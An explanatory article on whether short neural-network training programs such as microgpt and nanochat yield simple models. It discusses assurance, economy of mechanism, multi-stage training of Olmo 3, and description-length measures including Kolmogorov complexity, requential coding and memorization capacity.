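# Whether a short training program makes a trained neural network simple

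## What is a trained neural network, and what does it mean to assure one?

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as a coded piece of text or the pixels of an image, and combines them with its weights in a fixed pattern of multiplications and additions, called the architecture. The output is also numbers, for instance a probability for each letter that might come next. A computer program, rather than a person, sets the weights through a long series of small corrections based on example data. This process is called training. The finished model, which people then use, is the architecture together with its final weights.

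The training program is the human-written code that defines the architecture, the measure of error and the rule for correcting the weights. It can be very short. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a complete training program in about 200 lines of Python, with no outside libraries. Karpathy writes that beyond those lines "everything else is just efficiency." The program trains a network of 4,192 weights, similar in kind to the models behind ChatGPT, on a list of real first names so that it can invent new ones. A program for a model that can hold a conversation is longer, though still short by the standards of commercial software. Karpathy's earlier project nanochat, from October 2025, has around 8,000 lines, according to Simon Willison's *nanochat* (2025), and takes about $100 of rented computing to run. The networks grow much faster than the code. OpenAI's GPT-2,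 from 2019, had 1.6 billion weights, and modern language models have hundreds of billions, according to Karpathy's guide to *microgpt*.

### How training sets the weights

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the network is, and lower is better. In microgpt, the network reads a name letter by letter and at each point gives each of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and an end-of-name marker) a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that did come next, averaged over the name. A network that gives every symbol an equal chance, just under 4%, has a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 rounds of correction, Karpathy's network reaches about 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of 9% for the right symbol.

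The weights start out as small random numbers. At each step the program takes one or more training examples, called a batch, and works out for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. This list of slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. The program then moves every weight a short way in the downhill direction. If w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, and η (the learning rate) for a small number that sets the length of the move, the rule is

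w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t); batch)

and its name is gradient descent.

A network with a single weight illustrates the mechanism. Suppose it predicts w times x, and the data is one example, where x is 2 and the right answer is 6. If the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², its slope is 4(2w − 6). At w = 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so raising w will lower the loss. With η = 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6, and the loss falls to 0.64. A second step brings the weight to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. The rule doesn't contain the number 3. That value came from the data, and the same rule would end at a different weight with different data.

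The final weight depends on the step size and the order of the examples as well as the data. With η = 0.3, the first step overshoots to 5.8, the loss rises to about 31, and every later step increases it further. To see the effect of order, we can add a second example, where x is 1 and the right answer is 4, and take one step on each example, starting again from w = 1 with η = 0.1. The final weight is 2.88 if the old example comes first and 2.72 if the new one does. Real training programs also refine the update rule. Microgpt uses a variant named Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent slopes and uses them to adjust the length of the move, but the principle is the same, repeated over thousands or billions of weights at once.

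### Training as a function of its inputs

Training is therefore itself a function, and its output is the list of final weights:

final weights = Train(program, data, seed, settings, hardware)

Microgpt is small enough that a reader can find where most of these inputs enter. The program is the lines that define the architecture, the loss and the update. The settings are a few numbers in those lines: one layer, 1,000 steps, and a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and declines steadily. The file contains only a web address for the data, about 32,000 names, which the program downloads the first time it runs.

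The random seed, here 42, is a short number from which the computer generates a long sequence of random-looking choices. The same seed always produces the same sequence. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order in which the program shuffles the names. Because microgpt uses one name per step and stops after 1,000 steps, the shuffle also determines which thousand of the 32,000 names influence the weights. The file doesn't specify any hardware, but a machine running some version of Python has to carry out and round every sum.

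These five inputs together make up the training procedure. The program is the input that fits in 200 lines, or 8,000. People often say "the training code" to mean either the program or the whole procedure, so the two are easy to confuse. The formula doesn't specify how much of the finished model each input accounts for.

### What assurance requires

Someone who wants to rely on a finished model needs what engineers call assurance. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, defines assurance as the grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. The confidence must rest on objective evidence that is good enough for experts in the subject to agree that it supports the claim. An older definition in NIST's *Security Assurance* glossary entry is less strict and calls assurance a "measure of confidence", which a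 person could have without any grounds. Engineers usually present the stricter kind in an assurance case, which NIST's *assurance case* entry describes as a reasoned document that sets out claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions so that others can audit it.

Assurance always concerns a particular claim, and claims about the same model can differ enormously in what it takes to support them. Consider two about microgpt. One is that it never prints a name of more than 16 letters. The loop that prints a name runs at most 16 times and adds at most one letter each time, so anyone who reads Python can confirm the claim in a minute, without training anything. The other is that it prints an offensive word less than once in a million names. The code rules no sequence of letters out, since its formula gives every symbol some probability above zero, and how far above depends on 4,192 weights that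 do not exist until the program has run. The evidence for this second claim has to come from somewhere other than a quick reading of the file. (Safety standards in other industries divide on a related point, whether to look for evidence in the way a product was made or in the product.)

### Economy of mechanism

An old rule in computer security is to keep systems small enough to check. MIT computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in 1975 in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", published in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. The paper's eight design principles grew out of work on Multics, an early multi-user system (Smith, 2012). The first is economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible."

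Saltzer and Schroeder recommend small, simple designs for protection mechanisms because mistakes in them do not show in normal use, which seldom includes attempts at improper access. They give this reason on a page of their paper that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university security course. Suppose a hospital's record system has a flaw that lets any member of staff open any patient's file through the backup menu. Doctors who open only their own patients' files would not notice it. A mistake in the billing software would bring complaints within a month, but this flaw could remain for years, until somebody deliberately tried to open a file they shouldn't. People therefore have to look for such flaws, and the paper names two ways to do so: line-by-line inspection of the software and physical examination of the hardware. Those methods can succeed only on a small and simple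 design.

Security is hard to establish because it is a negative requirement. The system must prevent every unauthorized act, and no list of things it did correctly proves that it does. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that every penetration exercise on large general-purpose systems had found ways in, even when the designers had made security an important objective.

NIST retains the principle, asking that a design be as simple as practicable and that a protection mechanism be small and simple enough for someone to assess, but it grants that some complexity is unavoidable. Peter Neumann argues more sharply in *Fundamental Trustworthiness Principles* (2017) that designers should manage complexity that is intrinsic to the task, and that they deceive themselves if they think they can escape it by "pretending to practice 'simplicity'". Smith found that the principle had been "left far behind" in commercial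 practice, because companies sell improvements and every improvement adds something.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applied the 1975 principles to systems that learn from data. The reason for economy of mechanism, that normal use can leave flaws unnoticed, also applies to these systems. The loss reflects normal use because it averages the network's errors over the examples in the data. Two networks with the same loss can therefore behave quite differently on an input that the data never contained, so a low loss is weak evidence about rare behavior.

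Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to inspect the mechanism that does the protecting while the system is in use. Here that is the trained model, because the training program has finished its work by then. The training program would be easier to inspect because it is much smaller. A programmer can read microgpt in an afternoon, while reading GPT-2's weights aloud at one per second would take about fifty years. The listener would learn almost nothing, since a single weight has little meaning apart from the rest.

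### Three meanings of "simple"

Much of the disagreement over short training programs turns on the word "simple", which can mean at least three things.

Something may be **short to describe**, meaning that a few symbols are enough to specify it exactly. Description length measures this in bits. It may be **easy to inspect**, meaning that a competent person can confirm a stated property of it with modest effort. Or it may be **easy to predict**, meaning that one can tell what it will do in a new case without running it.

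These senses of "simple" tend to go together in everyday objects, which is presumably why one word covers them all, but they don't have to. A national railway timetable takes a long description, because it has many thousands of entries that no short formula generates, yet anyone can easily predict when the 8:15 is due to arrive by looking it up.

The program that shuffles the cards in a solitaire game is the reverse. It needs perhaps ten lines. It swaps the last card in the deck with one picked at random from the whole deck, then moves up one place and swaps that card with one picked at random from those not yet settled, and so on to the top. A reader can quickly confirm that the shuffled deck still has 52 different cards, because a swap neither loses nor duplicates a card. But even though all the code is visible and the seed fully determines the result, the only practical way to find out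 which card ends up on top when the seed is 42 is to run the program or carry out its steps by hand. Knowing that card doesn't help in guessing the top card for seed 43, which will probably be different.

The code of a short program that shuffles a deck of cards shows that the deck has 52 cards, but not what order they will end up in. That is fine for a card game, because players need a complete deck and would rather not know the order. Microgpt contains the same kind of shuffle, followed by 1,000 steps of gradient descent. When Karpathy ran it, it printed names including "kamon", "vialan" and "anna", which nobody could have predicted by reading its 200 lines of code. Whether that matters depends on the claim being assured. The code shows that no name will be longer than 16 letters, but not how often the program will print offensive words.

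Some people argue that because the training program is short, the network it produces is in effect simple, and that anyone who wants confidence in the network should examine the training procedure. Others reply that the real complexity comes from the data and the long, partly random optimization, so the finished model itself must be examined.

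## Why might a short training program make the model simple?

The case for calling a trained network simple starts from the program, which people can read from beginning to end. On whether a language model understands anything, Karpathy leaves the answer to the reader but adds that "the mechanism is fully contained in the 200 lines above." Few people who think this way set out the whole argument. It runs roughly as follows:

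1. The training program is short, and a competent programmer can understand all of it.
2. The finished model is only what comes out when a computer runs that program.
3. People who fully understand a process also understand what it produces.
4. The finished weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read.
5. Therefore, anyone who wants confidence in the model should examine the training procedure.

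The claim about shortness covers only the program, but the conclusion covers the whole training procedure, including the data. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to examine far more than a few hundred lines of code. The argument also needs to support the step from understanding a process to understanding its product, because that step fails in ordinary cases. For example, someone can understand how shuffling works without knowing the order of the shuffled cards.

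Some researchers do take that step. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes submitting a paper on how language models work out a word's meaning from its context. One reviewer objected that such research was unnecessary because people already know more or less how these models work. Trott doubts that many in the field agree, and the other reviewers found the topic important.

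### Understanding a network through its code

The clearest version of the argument comes from neuroscience. In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects in pictures. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about the appearance of many types of object in many types of scene. They conclude that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that makes it than through its finished properties, of the kind neuroscientists measure in brains, such as the connections between cells and the tuning of each cell (which sights or sounds make it respond).

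They compare two board games. Tic-tac-toe has a strategy that fits on an index card: win if you can, block if you must, make or prevent double threats, and otherwise prefer the center and then the corners. A network that has learned the game may have thousands of weights, but following the card works just as well. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and in more than two thousand years of study nobody has found a short list of rules for playing it well. A method for learning Go, however, fits on a page or two. The network plays against itself, and after each game the program adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts who will win and which moves will turn out well. People can understand that method completely, even if no compact account of the trained player exists.

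Code is more compact than weights because it expresses principles, while the weights of an object recognizer hold facts about the world, which are hard to compress. No principle implies that fire engines are usually red or that cats have pointed ears, so the network has to learn each fact from pictures and store it. Lillicrap and Kording accept that most of the information in a trained network therefore comes from the world and not from the code. Go is unusual because the program generates its own data by playing.

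Lillicrap and Kording think the trained network is complicated, so they recommend studying something else. Their subject is scientific understanding, not security.

The difference matters because a scientist can explain how vision works without explaining why fire engines are red, but someone vouching for a model can't ignore what it learned from its data. Suppose a hospital's model for reading X-rays has learned that images from one scanner usually show pneumonia, because that scanner is in the emergency ward. The learning rule has worked as its designers intended. The fault is in a fact the model learned, and a person could understand all 100 lines of the code without suspecting it.

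### How long the programs are

The claim that the program is short is easier to check, because Karpathy has published several minimal programs and anyone can count their lines. nanoGPT, one of his earlier projects, has a training loop of about 300 lines and a model definition of about 300 more. It reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2 in about four days on one machine with eight graphics processors, but it covers only the first stage of training. Nanochat also covers the later stages, and Karpathy's project page puts it at 8,304 lines in 44 files. In the table, a token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

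| Program | Lines of code | Weights in a model it trains | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | 4,192 | 32,033 names |
| nanoGPT | about 600 | 124 million | OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages |
| nanochat | 8,304 | 1.9 billion | 38 billion tokens |

Nanochat has about 40 times as much code as microgpt and about 450,000 times as many weights. Much of the extra code doesn't affect the size of the model, such as the code that tests the model or runs the web page where people chat with it. Making the model larger takes almost no code. A user can get from the basic nanochat model to one on the level of GPT-2 by fetching more data, setting the number of layers to 26 and processing the data in smaller portions so that it fits in memory.

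These counts leave out the compilers, libraries and hardware beneath the code. They also come from teaching projects, and larger efforts need more code. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 code repositories for a pair of models from Swiss universities, the larger of which has 70 billion weights. A team of engineers could still work through those repositories, which nobody could do with the weights. The claim therefore holds up well for human-written code.

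### The stages of a modern model

Microgpt trains once, on one kind of data, from random starting weights. The models that people use every day go through several rounds of training, with different data each time and sometimes a different loss. Most companies don't publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

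The longest stage is **pretraining**, in which the network learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and program code. Much of the work goes into choosing the text. Software removes duplicates, and trained classifiers sort the web pages into 24 topics and score their quality. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the worst 40% of pages are dropped and the best 5% appear seven times. Experiments with small models determined the balance of topics, which strongly favors science and software.

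**Midtraining** adds 100 billion tokens focused on skills the developers want, such as mathematics, programming and answering questions. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, so that it can handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.

The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In **supervised fine-tuning**, it trains on requests paired with suitable answers. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, these include long written-out chains of thought. **Preference tuning** then adjusts the weights to make the better answer in each pair more likely. Finally, in **reinforcement learning**, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. For a mathematics problem, the program can check the result. The update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so in this stage the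 model trains on text it has produced itself.

Even in nanochat, which has small versions of most of these stages, the later ones change what the model can do. Its score on a test of grade-school mathematics is 2.5% after midtraining, 4.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 7.6% after reinforcement learning.

Other open projects follow much the same order. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same six stages for a model trained on AMD chips. Training for Apertus 1.5 instead starts from the finished weights of Apertus 1.0, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, and ends, for the smaller model, with a round of training toward a published charter of principles.

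People also make decisions throughout, and the code doesn't record their reasons. For the mathematics part of midtraining, the Olmo developers considered 25 sources of data and ran 80 short trials to compare them. They did trial runs of the whole of midtraining in five major rounds, using different data mixtures. For fine-tuning, they compared four learning rates. They write that theory can't yet give the right settings for these later stages, especially reinforcement learning, so they have to experiment. After releasing the model, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the improved model as Olmo 3.1.

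The people who designed Olmo 3's training procedure knew it as well as anyone, yet they chose between mixtures, settings and intermediate versions by testing the resulting models. This counts against the conclusion that examining the procedure is enough.

### When earlier models are inputs

Other models wrote much of the midtraining data for Olmo 3. In Ettinger and colleagues' list, sources labeled "synthetic" make up about 58% of the tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages in a cleaner form. Another Alibaba model wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. The developers also generated 100 similar problems from each of 7,500 problems in a mathematics benchmark's training set.

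A line count misses nearly all of the information that a program takes from outside itself. A script that has Qwen3 rewrite a web page can be a dozen lines long, but the output depends on billions of weights that are not in the script. Similarly, a program needs only a line or two to load the 70 billion weights from which Apertus 1.5 starts. Like the web address in microgpt, these lines give the location of the information but don't contain it.

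The choice of the earlier model can affect the result. SwallowMath is a public dataset of mathematical web pages rewritten by Meta's Llama models. Its license restricted its use, so the Olmo developers made their own version with Qwen3, using the same instructions and source pages. In short trial runs, the Llama version raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 16.0 points, and the Qwen3 version raised it by 18.5. The Qwen3 version was also larger (5.6 billion tokens against 3.6 billion), so the difference may not be due to the model alone. A similar remake of a programming dataset produced a gain of 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. No one could have predicted either difference from the rewriting instructions alone.

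An examiner trying to trace the procedure all the way back would soon have to stop. Olmo 3 is about as open as a language model gets, but its ancestry still leads to closed companies within one step. Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen3 but not its training data, and OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4o mini.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that, whatever Qwen3 is like inside, it influenced Olmo 3 only through the text it wrote, which the Olmo developers have published. An examiner can treat that text like any other data and ignore where it came from, so there is no need to trace the chain of earlier models indefinitely. But the examiner still has to deal with the data, and the synthetic part of midtraining alone comes to over 57 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, and with three words to every four tokens, one person would need more than 300 years to read it without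 a break. The shortness of the program therefore gives little reason to expect that the procedure will be easy to examine.

### How much the program matters

The program could be a small part of the procedure and still be the part most worth examining, because there is good evidence that small changes to it have large effects. Better algorithms have driven much of the growth in what language models can do, alongside more computing power and more data. According to a later version of Karpathy's project page, a model with the abilities of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat can now train one for about $48. Part of that saving comes from faster chips and part from better methods.

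Some of this progress comes from outside the training program, because researchers usually count anything that achieves the same ability with less computation as algorithmic progress, including better data. But some of the largest gains came from ideas that take little code to express. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and its definition in nanoGPT takes about 300 lines.

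Reviewers have a strong reason to read the training program, because a single edit to it can change everything the model learns. In the one-weight example above, changing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 turned a training run that worked into one that never settled. But this doesn't support the idea that a short program makes a simple model. If a few characters can have such large effects, we can infer very little about a program's effects from its length. People usually discover them by training a model and testing it.

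### Genomes and brains

People on both sides of the argument draw a comparison with biology. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters from an alphabet of four, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its cells, and storing even one bit per connection would require a genome about 16,000 times as long. The genome must therefore contain something more like rules for growing a brain that can then learn than a wiring diagram, and the remaining detail comes from growth and experience. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that these rules, like the code of an artificial network, may be far easier to understand than the adult brain, and they want neuroscientists to pay more attention to development and learning.

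Steven Byrnes sets out the correspondence in a small table in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a person). The human genome corresponds to the code for training and running an AI agent, which in this example plays the video game Pac-Man. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained agent. Engineers take the place of evolution because they write the code.

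Byrnes places the simplicity in the code because learning algorithms work by a few general principles, for example that things seen once are likely to turn up again and that things are made of other things. Trained models are "horrifically complicated" because they have to capture details of the world, such as the shapes and colors of trucks. Byrnes therefore expects engineers building advanced AI to keep designing learning algorithms by hand and to leave the complicated part to automatic training, but admits to having no idea whether this would make the result safer.

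The comparison has limits even as an argument for simplicity. A genome of 775 megabytes is about 2,300 times the size of nanochat's code. Much of the genome may have no function, but even a tenth of it would be more than 200 times the size of the code. The table also omits what the learner experiences. This omission is easy to overlook with Pac-Man, because the game supplies the experience and is itself a small program. A language model's experience consists of trillions of tokens of human writing.

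The comparison supports examining the trained network itself when seeking assurance about it. Identical twins have the same genome and usually a similar upbringing, but an aviation authority would still require each twin to provide a training record and pass a flight test before licensing them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compare the training algorithm to natural selection and the trained model to an organism. The principles of natural selection fit in a few sentences, yet the organisms it has produced are extraordinarily intricate, and Lindsey and colleagues see the same contrast between simple training algorithms and the mechanisms inside language models. Byrnes compares the code to the genome instead of to evolution, but they all agree that a simple starting point doesn't make the result simple.

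Trott describes what people still don't know about a model when they know only how it was trained. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the objective, but they usually don't control which mechanisms form inside the model. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes. It gets good at this and, to everyone's surprise, also learns to drive. The builders know exactly what they trained it to do and how, but they don't know which cogs steer it. Some researchers hope to understand such mechanisms by studying how abilities form during training.

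Lindsey and colleagues examined Anthropic's finished Claude 3.5 Haiku model and found a small example of a mechanism that nobody wrote into the training program. When the model adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates roughly how large the answer is, another works out that it must end in 5, and together they give 95.

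## How much of the model's information comes from its training data?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's training program contains no handwritten method for adding 36 and 59, so the model must have acquired one from another part of the training procedure. Description length gives a way to work out how much each part contributes.

### The shortest program that prints the weights

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and stops, however long it takes to run. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string.

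The exact figure depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount. To run a Python program on a machine that accepts only some other language, a person can put a Python interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program prints. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition along with a rule about functions. Applying a function f to an object x adds at most the complexity of f, plus a constant:

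K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Training is a function of this kind. Suppose the hardware carries out every sum the same way each time, and count the settings as part of the training program. Someone could then build a program that prints the weights out of four pieces. Three of them print the training program, the data and the seed, each in the shortest possible way. The fourth is a few fixed instructions for running the first on the other two. The shortest program that prints the weights can't be longer than this one, so

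K(weights) ≤ K(program) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

Whether the code or the data takes more bits depends on scale. Only 1,000 names influence microgpt's weights. At seven symbols a name and just under five bits a symbol, they take about 33,000 bits, while its 200 lines of code, at 41 characters a line, take about 66,000. Nanochat's code takes about 2.7 million bits, but its 38 billion tokens of data take something like 150 billion bits even after good compression.

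The same reasoning gives an exact version of the claim that the network is simple. If the data is already at hand, the printing program doesn't have to contain it:

K(weights | data) ≤ K(program) + K(seed) + c

The left side is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights when given the data as input. For nanochat this is at most a few million bits plus the constant, although the model has 1.9 billion weights. The model is therefore simple only in the sense that someone who has the data needs very little more information to determine the weights.

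### Why the inequality gives only an upper limit

Training discards most of the information in the data. For example, the single-weight network from the first section could be trained on a million pairs of numbers, where the first number in each pair is random and the second is three times the first. Listing the pairs takes millions of bits, because nothing shorter reproduces a million random numbers. The weight ends up at 3, or within a rounding error of it, so the left-hand side of the inequality is far smaller than the right-hand side.

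The size of the stored weights sets another upper limit on the model's information. A billion weights at 16 bits each take 16 billion bits, however much text the network trained on, while the limit based on the data rises with every token.

Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem that any given formal system of mathematics has a threshold, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds it. Nearly all long strings are complex, but nobody can prove that a given file of weights contains billions of bits of information in this sense. Researchers can only lower the upper bound by finding shorter descriptions.

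Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which leads to odd results. A Go network that learns only by playing against itself uses no outside data, so its weights have a short description no matter how well it plays. This is one reason Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

### Compressing a model by replaying its training

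A network that predicts text well can also compress it. If the network gives a token a probability of 1/16, a standard method called arithmetic coding can record that token in log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and more likely tokens take fewer bits. The number of bits equals the network's loss on the token, measured in bits.

Prequential coding sends a model from one computer to another. The sender and receiver both have the training program and the seed, so they can build the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of data using that network's probabilities. The receiver's network gives the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the batch. Both then train on the batch, so their networks remain identical, and the sender encodes the second batch with the improved network.

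The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training, or the area under the loss curve. For microgpt, the first letters would take about 4.75 bits each and the last ones about 3.4. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

This code has to reproduce the data exactly, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) identify as its weakness in *Requential Coding*. Even the best possible predictions leave some uncertainty about which of several suitable words a writer will choose, so the code must record every choice. If a network has learned all it can and trains on another billion tokens, the message keeps growing at the same rate though the model doesn't change. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network, which leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area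 is an estimate of the information in the model, but nobody could rebuild the model from it.

### Letting a teacher choose the examples

Qiu and colleagues' own method, requential coding, no longer sends the real data. It uses two networks. The receiver will rebuild the one called the student, and only the sender has the other, called the teacher. In the simplest version they share an architecture and starting weights, and the teacher trains on real data. Each step of the code then goes as follows:

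1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from its own probabilities. It uses a shared seed, so the receiver can regenerate any candidate from its number.
2. The sender picks one candidate, by a rule that gives the chosen batches the same statistics as batches written by the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate.
4. Sender and receiver both train the student on it.

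The average cost of a step is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks. If Q(x) is the probability that the teacher gives to a batch x, and P(x) the student's probability, then

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two networks give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose a text consists only of the letters "a" and "b". The student gives each letter a probability of 1/2, while the teacher gives "a" a probability of 3/4 and "b" 1/4. The sender goes through the student's candidates, accepting every "a" and accepting each "b" with probability 1/3. Three quarters of the accepted letters are then "a", which matches the teacher's probabilities. The divergence is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. Sending a particular letter with the student's probabilities would take a full bit.

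Each message also carries a small overhead, which would outweigh the saving on a single letter, so Qiu and colleagues treat a batch of more than 100,000 tokens as one message. Finding the right candidate for such a batch would take an impractically long search, because the number of candidates doubles with every bit of divergence. But they can measure the code's length without that search by drawing batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They prove that a code of about this length exists.

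The tests used networks with about 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, drawn from two collections of web text and one of small images. Per token, the requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter than the prequential one. The prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each, so it did not compress them, while the requential code took less than 4 bits per weight. For networks with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the best performance for a fixed amount of computation, the requential code took close to 1 bit per weight, and this number fell as networks got larger.

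As the number of weights grew about a hundredfold, networks also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, because a larger network learns more from each token and needs less correction. Rebuilding the larger network takes more computation, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that using as much computation on the smaller ones could compress them further. Even so, the result undermines the argument that a network must be complex because it has billions of weights.

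The length of a network's code also depends on the kind of data it was trained on. Networks trained on 5 billion tokens of random strings had very short codes, although random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity of any data. Networks trained on images had longer codes, and those trained on text had the longest. A model learns the regularities it can find in the data, and random strings have none.

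The code exactly reproduces only the student, which trained on text of its own. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the student is only an approximate copy with a similar loss, so a claim about rare behavior that holds for the student may fail for the original. The code also never gets shorter, so it still includes whatever the student learned early and later lost. To recover the weights, the receiver has to run the whole training again. A code of a billion bits is short in the first section's sense, but it is no easier to inspect than the weights.

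### A ledger for one model

The following example uses these figures to compare the ingredients of a single model. It assumes a network of 1 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens by a program about as long as nanochat.

| Item | Basis of the estimate | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | 8,000 lines, 41 characters a line, 8 bits a character | 2.6 million |
| Random seed | one 64-bit number | 64 |
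| Weights as stored | 16 bits each | 16 billion |
| Data, in the prequential code | 4 bits a token | 80 billion |
| Student model, in the requential code | 1 bit a weight | 1 billion |

The receiver of a requential code also needs the program and the seed, so the full description comes to about 1.003 billion bits, of which the program makes up roughly 0.25%. The rest records how the teacher's probabilities differed from the student's. If the teacher had not trained on real data, the two networks would have stayed identical and the sender would have had almost nothing to transmit.

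The billion bits are also only an eightieth of the length of the prequential code, or one bit for every 20 tokens. Most of the information in the data is therefore not needed to reach this level of performance, and a list of everything in the training data would include far more than the model contains.

In the ledger, Python, its libraries and the hardware are part of the agreed machine, since they are the same for every model trained with them. The ratio of 20 tokens per weight is a bigger limitation. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on up to about 840 tokens per weight, and the figure of 1 bit per weight may not hold for models like that.

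Information that takes up a small share of the bits can still be important. The hospital model's mistake about the scanner, for example, may take up only a few bits.

### How much a network can memorize

The requential code measures how many bits are enough to specify a model after ordinary training. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead measured how many bits of data a network can hold. They trained small networks on random sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so a network can predict it only by memorizing it. They then calculated how many bits the trained network saved in encoding the sequences.

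As the number of sequences increased, the total saving rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.9 million weights, for instance, held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences' worth. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Most of the bits in a file of weights therefore do not store data.

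Other experiments have given different figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could therefore hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which follows Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels, found about 0.8 bits. The capacity evidently depends on the network, the task and the length of training, so the figure of 3.6 does not apply in every case.

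Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which they put at about 7 terabytes. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, the highest of these figures, the model could hold only 3.6 gigabytes, about one part in 1,900 of the data.

When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they memorized less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network at capacity has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns. They also estimate that, with the amounts of training data now typical, a standard test based on the loss can't tell whether an average passage was in the training data. This estimate assumes data without duplicates, and the test could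 still detect an unusual or frequently repeated passage. A list of the training documents doesn't show which details a model has retained.

### Whether training favors simple functions

One explanation for the large gap between a billion bits and 16 billion is that training tends to find simple solutions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using functions small enough to analyze thoroughly. Each function takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions, most of which have no pattern.

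Researchers first gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. They estimated each function's complexity with a measure based on file compression, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Each simple function came up far more often than each complex one, and a function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, roughly doubling with each extra bit. The two effects nearly cancel, so the network was about as likely overall to compute a simple function as a complex one.

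Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the first half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the second. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple. When they weakened the networks' preference for simplicity by starting from more widely spread weights, performance on simple targets dropped sharply. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. Experiments with images of handwritten digits and everyday objects showed a similar pattern.

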